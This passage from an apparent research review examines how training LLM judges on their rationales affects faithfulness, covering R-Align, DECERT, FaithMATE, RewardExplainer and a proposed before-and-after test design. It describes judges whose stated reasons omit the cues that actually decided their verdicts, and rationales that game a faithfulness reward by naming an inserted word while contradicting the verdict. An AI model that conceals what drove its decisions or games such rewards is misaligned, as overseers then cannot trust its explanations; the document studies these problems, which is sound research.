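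Rewarding only verdicts can make the reasons worse. After such training, the reasons listed by Wang and colleagues' judge covered 21% of the experts' points, down from 25%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that verdict accuracy rose slightly under similar training, from 74.5% to 75.1%, while coverage of the reference reasons fell from 68% to 54%. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judges trained this way compare the answers on several criteria before choosing. The accuracy of their final verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but their accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

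These measures show that the rationales moved away from the reasons people gave, not that they became unfaithful. If o3-mini really did choose by layout, its rationale was an accurate report of a bad decision. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide its real goals, and a judge that openly cites emoji isn't hiding anything.

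### Matching the experts' reasons

Wang and colleagues trained judge models to give reasons closer to human ones. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences. A language model split the explanations into short, specific points. The judge listed its reasons in order of importance and then gave its verdict. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the experts' points, using each only once so that one broad reason couldn't match several.

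The score for the reasons is their *average precision*:

AP = (1/H) · Σₖ P(k) · I(k).

H is the number of expert points, P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match an expert point, and I(k) is 1 if reason k matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first, third and fourth match. AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.60. If the three matching reasons had come last, AP would be about 0.36, so the judge scores higher by putting the experts' reasons first.

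The final reward is AP multiplied by 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. Here is how that compares with simply adding the two scores:

| Verdict | AP | Verdict reward only | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two rewards are added, the judge can get either one without the other. If they are multiplied, it gets nothing unless its verdict is right and it gives at least one matching reason. In GRPO, though, the two rules differ only for groups that contain a wrong verdict. If every verdict in a group is right, adding instead of multiplying raises every reward by 1, and subtracting the group average removes that difference.

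Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the judge's reasons. This weakened the consistency between its reasons and its verdicts, and the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

*RightDiff* compared addition and multiplication, using a similar score for reasons. At the start, 10.8% of the judge's right verdicts lacked matching reasons. Addition reduced this to 9.8% and multiplication to 4.6%. Verdict accuracy was also higher with multiplication (77.7% against 75.8%). But addition can work with a different score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* added a reward for agreeing with a separate model that judged one criterion at a time and never saw the final verdict. This discouraged the judge from making every criterion favor its final choice. Together with guidance from reference criteria, the reward raised accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 65.8%, and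 final accuracy to 76.7%.

Wang and colleagues trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. Their baselines had the same training but were rewarded only for their verdicts. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge can spot small differences in content without being swayed by style, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge and reasoning. They also used each 30-billion-parameter judge to train another language model, which they tested on Arena Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests.

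| | Verdict reward only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy, 14B judge | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B judge | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Expert points covered, HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Expert points covered, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Arena Hard, difficult prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
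| Arena Hard, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The downstream gain on creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the gain on difficult prompts is not. The improvement in the judge's reasons also carried over only weakly to new material. On creative writing, which is not in HelpSteer3 and was annotated by different people, the untrained judge already covered 23.9% of the points. Verdict-only training lowered that share, and the combined reward mostly prevented the decline.

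### R-Align: a second judge checks the rationale

Two similarly accurate judges can have very different effects on the models they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different open judge, Qwen3-14B or RRM-32B. The judges agreed with human preferences about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), and both copies' rewards rose steadily. But the copy trained with RRM-32B got worse on a broad set of tests, while the other kept improving.

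Lai and colleagues attribute this to *spurious correctness*, in which a judge reaches the right verdict but its rationale misses the decisive reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's were spurious in this sense.

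R-Align gives a second judge the first judge's rationale and a reference rationale. The second judge finds the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the first judge named them. The reward is the product of two yes-or-no scores, so it is 1 if the verdict is right and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise.

Only some of the references draw on human experts' reviews. For HelpSteer3, the language model Gemini 3 Pro merged several experts' reviews into one rationale. The other training data, which covered general preferences, code and math, had labels but no reviews, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. If Gemini found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label by minor ones such as tone or formatting. A judge trained on these explanations learns to agree with text that Gemini wrote to defend a verdict it had been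 given.

The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the average score, over eight benchmarks, of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with that judge. This model scored 53.9 before training.

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: spurious | Model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
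| Verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

For the 8-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training barely changed spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (45.8% before, 44.6% after), so the decline isn't universal. R-Align lowered it to 34.6%. The model trained with this R-Align judge did better on open-ended conversation than the one trained with the verdict-only judge, but worse on a test of following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3).

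Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, downstream performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 cases where the judge gave both the right verdict and a matching rationale, and 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone. That gap is striking, but it comes from only a handful of judges, several of which the team had trained itself.

The measure of spurious correctness is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro prepared the references and graded the rationales against them. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 53 rationales, but other models may be less reliable graders. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write correct answers with flawed rationales and then judge their own work. The models varied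 widely in how often they recognized the flaws.

### DECERT: the same verdict with a better justification

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used no reference rationales. Its method, DECERT, comes closer than any other published work to tuning rationales while holding the verdict fixed.

One of their examples asks how many hours light takes to travel a given distance. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while answer B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two judgments both pick A, but one identifies the error and the other accepts "about 5 minutes" as correct, preferring A largely for its presentation. A reward based only on the verdict would treat these judgments as equal.

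DECERT gives each rationale three scores from 0 to 1:

- *Soundness* is whether its claims are true of the answers and its conclusions follow from them.
- *Coverage* is how many of the important differences it mentions. Another model lists these differences without seeing any of the judgments.
- *Decision support* is how firmly its conclusions on separate criteria favor the verdict.

For decision support, each criterion has a weight. In coding questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale establishes that the chosen answer is better on the first two criteria and ignores the others. DECERT counts the ignored criteria against the verdict, which gives a margin of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and rescales this to (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65.

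The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so one very low score pulls it down. In the light example, the better rationale scores 0.94, 1.00 and 1.00, for a mean of 0.98. The worse one scores 0.23, 0.50 and 1.00, for a mean of 0.49. Both have perfect decision support, so a measure of rationale–label consistency alone could not separate them.

Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments for each HelpSteer3 case, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If all eight verdicts were right, they paired the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest, provided the scores differed enough. If only some were right, they paired a judgment that reached the right verdict with one that didn't. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on the best judgments, then applied DPO to about 8,000 pairs. Only about 3,000 of these pairs had the same verdict on both sides, so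 the training as a whole did not hold verdicts fixed.

Even a same-verdict pair can affect the verdict. DPO works with the probability of the whole judgment, which splits into two parts:

log π(judgment) = log π(rationale | case) + log π(verdict | case, rationale).

Training lowers the probability of both the rationale and the verdict in the rejected judgment, so it also discourages the judge from giving the right verdict after a weak rationale. This might make verdicts depend more on what the rationales say. To tune only the rationale, a developer would have to leave the verdict's tokens out of the loss.

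The comparison judges learned from the same data, with pairs chosen only by whether the verdict was right. JudgeBench accuracy here counts a case as correct only if the judge got it right with the answers in both orders.

| | Llama, verdict signal only | Llama, DECERT | Qwen, verdict signal only | Qwen, DECERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 39.1% | 42.6% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

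The rationales improved too. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, average precision rose from 0.206 for the base model to 0.221 without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 with them, although DECERT used no human reasons in training. The share of reasons whose conclusions did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Sun and colleagues did not use their judges to train other models, so DECERT has no downstream result to compare with those of the other two.

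### Do better reasons lead to better verdicts?

All three teams argue that a judge's reasons inform its verdicts. According to Wang and colleagues, a judge rewarded only for its verdicts stops doing laborious checks, such as verifying a character limit, because simpler signals predict the label about as well. Rewarding specific reasons keeps the checks worthwhile. Because the judge writes its reasons first, the results of a check can inform the verdict.

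The accuracy gains over matched baselines support this, and so do R-Align's downstream results. The model in training receives the judge's verdicts but not its rationales, so if it learns more from an R-Align judge, that judge's verdicts on the new answers were probably more useful. On HelpSteer3, the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge was barely more accurate than its verdict-only counterpart (73.1% against 72.9%), but the model trained with it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the model trained with the counterpart. The two judges' verdicts may really have differed in ways the benchmark didn't detect.

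The same-verdict pairs in DECERT are the most direct evidence, because both judgments in a pair give the right answer. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. However, the preferred judgments may often have come from GPT-4o, so the judge could have been learning from a stronger model in general. The gain also depended on the score used to build the pairs. When Sun and colleagues used an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, RM-Bench accuracy was 43.0%, lower than with verdict-only training.

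Training on rationales can probably improve verdicts, but it is less clear whether the improvement depends on the reasons the judge writes. Experts' reasons show which features people care about, and a judge could learn to weigh those features without using its own written reasons, because the same weights produce both its reasons and its verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two judges received almost identical verdict rewards during training while their scores for reasons drifted far apart, so good verdicts on familiar data did not require good reasons. Kumar and Talukdar tested the role of the text in NILE by swapping in arguments from other cases, but none of the three papers reports doing the same with a judge's reasons.

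### Which features decided the verdict?

Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer but has learned to list the reasons an expert would give. Whenever the longer answer is also the better one, the judge's reasons match the experts' points, pass R-Align's second judge and score well on all three of DECERT's measures. When the longer answer is worse, the wrong verdict loses the judge its reward, as it would in verdict-only training. A rationale that gave length as the reason would usually score poorly under all three methods. These methods can therefore train a judge either to stop using length or to keep using it without mentioning it.

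A researcher could tell these outcomes apart by editing the Tips ads. Shortening the first answer's ads to fit the limit would test whether the verdict depends on the reason o3 gave, and removing the emoji from the second answer would test whether it depends on the emoji instead. The three papers do not report how often such edits change a judge's verdict, or how often its rationale mentions the features responsible, before and after training. Agreement with experts is still a common standard in newer work. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, scores critiques by their overlap with a checklist of human reasons, so it measures plausibility.

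DECERT came closest to this test. It edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the rationale's assessment of that issue also changed. For Llama, it changed in 88.9% of cases after training, up from 64.5% before. This shows that the rationale responds to the evidence it cites, but the measure does not cover the verdict, so a judge that chose by length could pass by describing each answer accurately. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish faithfulness to the model's decision process.

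The researchers did measure how one feature, the order of the answers, affected the verdict. Swapping the order changed 32% of the base Qwen model's verdicts and 19% after DECERT training. For Llama, the figure fell from 39% to 26%. Both models therefore relied less on order after training, but this comparison covers the whole training process, not just the rationale pairs. The researchers did not report whether any rationale mentioned the effect of order when order changed the verdict.

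Planted cues have exposed such omissions in other judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then switched the labels. On a creative-writing dataset, this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%, always in favor of the "new" answer. The judges also favored answers labeled as coming from a human or an expert. Their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to six kinds of cue, including the author's age, gender and ethnicity, and again finds that judges don't acknowledge the cues' influence. Neither study compares a judge before and after training on its rationales, so they can't show whether rewarding better justifications would make these omissions more or less common.

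## Rewarding faithfulness itself

Developers could score a rationale on how well it matches the causes of the verdict, rather than on how it reads. Ferreira and colleagues went partway by telling a reward model whether a hint had changed the answer, and Hase and colleagues' game rewarded rationales that helped a simulator. Newer methods edit the input, the reasoning or the model itself, and base the reward on what changes.

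The main difficulty is that whether a rationale is correct depends on the model giving it. "We removed this post because of the slur" can be correct for model A and false for model B, although both read the same post. It can also become false for model A if training the rationales changes the shared weights so that slurs no longer affect A's verdicts. As Cheah and colleagues point out, developers therefore can't write a set of correct rationales once and reuse it for other models, or even for later steps of the same training run. They have to keep testing the current model, which can be slow. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* reports that its fastest test takes 0.04 seconds per question on one A100 processor and its slowest takes 20 minutes.

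An early attempt, *FaithLM* (2024), avoids the problem by not training any model. One language model explains another model's answer. A helper then writes the opposite of the explanation and adds it to the question. The more the answer changes, the higher the explanation scores. In the paper's example, a model answers that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt states that similar poles pull each other closer, the answer flips, so the explanation scores well. The explainer sees its earlier attempts and their scores and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

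Scores rose on all three sets of questions. But the search gets up to 20 tries and stops as soon as an explanation passes the test used for the final score, so some of the gain may come from the repeated tries. A false explanation can also pass the test. If the prompt states that a post contains no threat, model A might keep the post despite the slur, and its rationale about threats would then look faithful. The model being explained doesn't change, so its accuracy can't suffer. Automated graders rated the explanations as closer to human-written ones than the baselines' explanations were, which suggests they also became more plausible.

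### Mention the word only if it mattered

Cheah and colleagues did train the model. They illustrate their method with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful rationale for the new answer should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the rationale should leave the word out. The reward is 1 if the inserted word changes the answer and the rationale mentions the word, or if neither happens, and 0 otherwise.

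For each training case,

1. the model gives its verdict with and without the insertion;
2. in a fresh context, it receives the edited case and its own verdict, and writes 16 rationales;
3. a program searches each rationale for the inserted word;
4. GRPO makes the rationales that earned the reward more likely.

The training updates apply only to the words of the rationale. This is the setup that might decouple rationales from verdicts, except that the score comes from an intervention instead of a reader's opinion.

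The insertions were either random adverbs and adjectives or opinions that always favored a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The insertion changed the verdict in half the cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the possible reward.

Like Siegel and colleagues, Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the verdict and whether the model mentions it. If a model mentions the insertion in 80 of 100 cases where the insertion changed the verdict and in 20 of 100 where it didn't, the correlation is 0.6. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The new datasets in the table are ComVE and StrategyQA.

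| | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large compared with the margins of error of about 0.04. On new datasets, the training worked well only for Qwen with opinions, and it had no clear effect with random words. It also carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to the other. According to the paper's text, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words. In the results table, however, 0.178 is the score for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and training on random words left the score for opinions at 0.06.

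The model could have achieved much of its success with opinions by learning to mention the teacher whenever their verdicts match, without any access to what caused its own verdict. This rule would work because the opinion always favors a wrong answer, so a model that agrees with it has probably been swayed. It should work especially well when there are only two possible answers, as in both of the new datasets.

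In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their verdict. After this training, Qwen's answers on familiar datasets correlated with the truth at 0.55 for inserted random words and 0.59 for inserted opinions. But models trained this way still failed to mention the influential insertions when they explained their verdicts.

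The researchers looked for two ways of gaming the reward. They found no increase in copying from the prompt, but the rationales became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Their examples suggest that the reward also depends too much on the exact word inserted. In one, inserting "tutorially" changed the verdict to the option that Remy "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". A trained model wrote that Remy would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the verdict but earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word. In another, the starting model discussed "the idea of smiling" after the researchers had inserted "smilingly", and the program counted this as no mention. Some of the improvement could therefore be a change in wording.

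The researchers also did not solve the answer-key problem. They recorded which insertions changed the starting model's verdicts and used those records throughout training. They warn that the trained model's verdicts may have drifted, but they did not measure the drift or any change in accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores used the trained model's verdicts or the starting model's. If they used the starting model's, the table shows how well the new rationales describe the starting model, not the trained one. Nobody rated the rationales for plausibility, so we don't know whether training made them less plausible to readers.

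### From one style of explanation to another

Doi and colleagues built training examples from the most influential word in each input, which they had found by testing every word in turn. They turned this word into one of three kinds of explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the explanation could

- name the word ("hate");
- repeat the sentence with the word blanked out;
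- change the word so that the verdict flips ("I love waking up early").

Two versions of Tulu-2 learned to imitate 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve their other skills. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it described changed the verdict. Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. In the sentiment task, for instance, the rate for the smaller model's explanations that named a word rose from 12% to 30%, close to the rate for the most influential words.

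Training on one style of explanation sometimes improved another. After learning to name the decisive word in sentiment examples, the larger model also got better at blanking words out and at rewriting sentences to flip its verdict. The improvement at flipping is surprising because a flipped sentence goes against the original verdict instead of supporting it, as a named word does. That improvement is based on 1,069 explanations. Other results are much less certain because the researchers excluded explanations that broke the format, which left 175 for blanking out and only one each for two other combinations.

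The gains transferred reliably to new tasks only for naming words. Training on sentiment raised the faithfulness rate by 7 points on SNLI and 4 points on news topics. The words the model named also changed to suit the task, from "hate" and "love" to "Iraq" and "Google", so it was not just repeating a fixed list.

The paper reports no significant drop in accuracy, but its figures show some large ones. After learning to name words, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on SNLI and from 82% to 60% on news topics, although it rose from 71% to 79% on sentiment. The drops could inflate the faithfulness scores, because less certain verdicts change more easily, whichever word the researcher removes. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this effect. The explanations are easy to read because they involve a single word, but they leave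 out any reasoning that links the word to the verdict.

### From one metric to another

A model can improve on the test it was trained on without becoming more faithful in other respects. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* examines this with a method called FaithMATE. The paper is also the sixth chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

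In FaithMATE, the model writes 40 pieces of reasoning for each question, and one faithfulness metric ranks them. The model then either imitates the highest-ranked one or learns through DPO to prefer it to the lowest-ranked one. The metric replaces the reward model used in ordinary preference tuning.

Four of the metrics alter the reasoning and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes:

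- *Early Answering* cuts the reasoning short.
- *Filler Token* replaces it with dots.
- *Adding Mistake* replaces a word with its opposite.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords part of the reasoning but keeps its meaning.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, confidence should fall in the first three tests and stay the same in the fourth. A fifth metric, called *parametric*, changes the model instead of the text. The researchers train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, check whether the answer changes, and repeat this for every step. They also measured CC-SHAP but did not train on it.

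The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). The table shows how often training on one metric improved the score on that metric or on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five metrics | The same metric | 55 of 60 |
| One of the four text edits | The other three text edits | 96 of 144 |
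| One of the four text edits | Parametric | 40 of 48 |
| Parametric | The four text edits and CC-SHAP | 48 of 60 |

The last row includes one training run that the researchers left out of their own count because it did exceptionally badly. Without that run, the figure is 47 of 55.

Training nearly always improved the metric it targeted, but often didn't improve the others. If scores moved at random, about half would rise, so 96 of 144 rising is modest evidence of transfer between text edits. For Llama on OpenBookQA, DPO on Adding Mistake raised that score from 0.10 to 0.19 but didn't change Early Answering. The average gain across all metrics was small, at 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for imitation, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

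Some metrics may conflict. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. A model does well on Adding Mistake if it changes its answer when the reasoning changes, and on Paraphrasing if it keeps its answer when only the wording changes. It could therefore do well on Adding Mistake by becoming sensitive to every edit, which would hurt its Paraphrasing score. Something like this may have happened when the researchers merged the Llama models trained on Early Answering and Filler Token. The Early Answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the Paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

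The researchers recommend the parametric metric as a training target because its gains carried over to the other metrics more consistently. This metric is also the 20-minute test, so using it to score 40 samples per question is slow. The thesis gives confidence intervals for two sets of runs. In each set, 43 of 50 changes are distinguishable from zero, but some of these are declines. Sun reports that DPO on Early Answering lowered Gemma's parametric score on LogiQA by 0.066.

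Accuracy held up better here than in Doi and colleagues' experiments. On OpenBookQA it rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 points with imitation and 6.3 points with DPO. On LogiQA the average change was close to zero. The reasoning stayed about the same length, and some of it became easier to follow. Before training, one model chose a spa trip to improve health but argued that the main benefit of a spa "is often aesthetic services or stress reduction". Afterwards, it connected the trip to a fact in the prompt about the benefits of rest. The second explanation supports the verdict better, and a reader would prefer it, but it may be no more accurate about why the model chose the spa.

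FaithMATE excluded tests of whether models admit to using a planted hint, because the results of such tests depend on how one identifies an admission. FaithMATE's results therefore can't show whether training on these metrics would reverse the kind of concealment that a quality score might encourage.

### An explainer trained on experiments

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for verdicts and explanations. The verdicts are the scores that a frozen reward model gives to two responses, and a second model is trained to explain why one response scored higher. This largely solves the answer-key problem, because the causes of the reward model's scores can't change during training.

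The explainer lists features that might explain the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another language model tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. For a question about which animals are predators, adding bullet points or labels raised the lower score by 1.2 points, and removing them reduced the higher score by 0.8.

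He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then used DPO to make it prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't. The table shows results for the smallest explainer, with 4 billion parameters, on response pairs it had not seen in training. The quality score is another model's rating of the text, from 0 to 2.

| Reward model explained | Passed both tests, imitation only | Passed both tests, after DPO | Quality, imitation only | Quality, after DPO |
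|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 32.3% | 48.4% | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| Skywork | 27.1% | 41.4% | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| RM-Mistral | 38.0% | 42.9% | 1.41 | 1.55 |

Training an explainer separately therefore doesn't have to make it less faithful. The effect depends on the training signal, and here a signal from interventions improved the explanations on both measures. The two measures overlap, though, because the quality rating measures whether the listed features distinguish the two responses, which the researchers also check before they make any edits. The rating doesn't measure whether people find the explanations clear or useful.

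More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, and a pass is not conclusive, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. The edits can also change more than the feature being tested. For a question about why cattle can fly, one explanation was that the better response answers directly before giving context. To test this, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response that said cattle have "wings or the ability to fly". The reward model's score rose by 2.7 points, but that may be because the new sentence also made the response more accurate.

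To guard against gaming, He and colleagues used one model to make the edits in training and a different one in the final evaluation. They also checked the explainer for repetition and found that fewer than 1% of the explanations for the same pair were close paraphrases of each other. But an explanation that passes for one pair of responses may not be a general rule. When they summarized RM-Mistral's preferences across 100 pairs, the list included both answering the request with minimal digression and expanding beyond it with broader context.

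Training the explainer couldn't change the reward models' accuracy, but He and colleagues later used the explanations to improve the verdicts. They identified features that raised scores without improving the response, such as padding and polished wording, and added them to worse responses. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better responses. RM-Mistral's accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 points of the gain. On a general test of judging ability, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2%, a slightly smaller drop than with the ordinary data.

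## How to test a model before and after its rationales are tuned

Two teams have each done half of a direct test. Sun and colleagues tuned judge models partly on pairs of rationales for the same verdict, but did not measure whether the rationales mentioned what had decided it. Ferreira and colleagues measured what their models relied on and whether the reasoning mentioned it, both before and after tuning, but their reward model scored the verdict and the reasoning together. A researcher with a single classifier can do both halves. The design below assumes a joint moderation model that gives its verdict before its rationale, but it also works for inference tasks such as e-SNLI.

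### Five versions of one model

The researcher first trains a starting model on correct labels and human rationales. This model must rely on at least one cue that the researcher can remove, and its rationales must mention that cue fairly often, because an acknowledgment rate near zero cannot fall much further. The researcher then trains four copies of the model further.

| Version | Further training |
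|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Correct labels, with no loss on the rationale |
| Rationales only | Preference pairs of two rationales for the same post and verdict, with no loss on the verdict |
| Both | Both kinds of training, in the same amounts |
| Random order | The same rationale pairs, but a coin toss decides which rationale counts as preferred |

The main comparison is between the rationales-only version and the random-order control. Both train on the same texts for the same number of steps, so any difference should come from the grader's preferences. If acknowledgment falls equally in both, the more likely cause is further training on this kind of text. Comparing the version trained on both rationales and verdicts with the verdicts-only version shows whether tuning the rationales has the same effect when label training is also changing the weights.

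Random preferences largely cancel out, so the control may stay closer to the starting model than the rationales-only version does, which would weaken the comparison. The researcher should report how far each version has moved, for instance as a KL divergence, and where possible compare checkpoints that have moved equally far.

All versions of the model need to be the same size, because Kalyvas and colleagues found that their faithfulness measure rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, which is as large as many effects of tuning. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. In the main experiment, the prompt should not forbid using the cue, because a ban gives the grader a separate reason to mark down rationales that admit using it. A second experiment can add the ban.

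### Check the verdicts first

A lower acknowledgment rate may only mean that the model relies less on the cue, so the first step is to check whether the verdicts or their causes have changed. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two versions that each label 84% of posts correctly could disagree on up to 32% of them. Accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for written reasoning, 185 of 790 correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning.

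The researcher should therefore compare the verdicts post by post, then measure each version's reliance on each cue instead of reusing old measurements. Cheah and colleagues warn that some of their gains may come from the trained model's verdicts drifting towards the outdated measurements. With a separate explainer and a frozen classifier, the verdicts cannot change, so this step is unnecessary.

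### The cue test

*Planted* cues are features that the researcher adds. For example, the researcher could add the tag "reported by three users" to the starting model's training data, more often on posts that should be removed, so that the model learns to use it. The researcher knows where the tag is and can delete it cleanly. *Natural* cues, such as slurs or dialect, are more realistic but harder to isolate and easy to overlook. Siegel and colleagues describe a search covering hiring, loans and university admissions, which found biases that eight language models had left out of their explanations. Some were familiar, such as race and religion, but others included Spanish fluency and formal writing. The test should include cues that a grader would accept as reasons and cues that a grader would not, since tuning may affect them differently.

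Each test post needs three forms: the original, one with the cue removed or replaced by something neutral, and one with an unrelated word replaced. The third form shows how often an edit unrelated to the cue changes the verdict. People should confirm that the correct label is the same for all three. For subtle cues, Ferreira and colleagues suggest using one language model to mark the relevant words and another to rewrite them.

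The researcher can read the model's probability of "remove" directly if the verdict comes first, but has to sample several complete responses to each form of the post if the rationale comes first. The benefit of extra samples shrinks quickly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. No number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

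Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, just to reduce noise. Suppose a slur raises the probability of removal from 55% to 95%. At temperature zero, the model would remove the post either way, and the slur would seem to have no effect.

The model removes one post in nine of ten responses when it contains the slur and in four of ten when it doesn't, so reliance is 50 points. Three of the nine removal rationales cite the slur as a reason, an acknowledgment rate of 33%. If that rate also holds for the removals the slur caused, then *silent reliance*, the part of the effect that the rationales leave out, is 50 × 0.67, or about 33 points. Averaging these results over posts avoids the majority votes that seem to have inflated Ferreira and colleagues' figures.

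### Grading the acknowledgments

A program that searches for the cue word can miss synonyms, and it will count a rationale that calls the word irrelevant as mentioning it. A grader should instead sort rationales by whether they give the cue as a reason, mention it without giving it as a reason, or leave it out, and count only the first kind as acknowledgments.

A language model can do most of this work, but its errors matter. The grader Ferreira and colleagues used on BiasQA erred mostly by reporting acknowledgments that weren't there, but it also missed some real ones. In one response, the model reasoned that "butcher" is a male noun, and the grader did not count this as a stereotype.

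Suppose a grader catches 90% of real acknowledgments and wrongly reports an acknowledgment in 10% of the other rationales. If the true rate fell from 60% to 20%, the measured rate would fall from 58% to 26%. People should label a sample of rationales from every version of the model, without knowing which version wrote each one, because tuning changes the style of the text and may change the grader's error rate.

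### Inserting words

The cue test covers only the cues the researcher has thought of. The counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* searches more widely. Its simple form inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, trying four positions and four words at each. A second form uses a T5 model trained to suggest insertions that lead to a chosen verdict.

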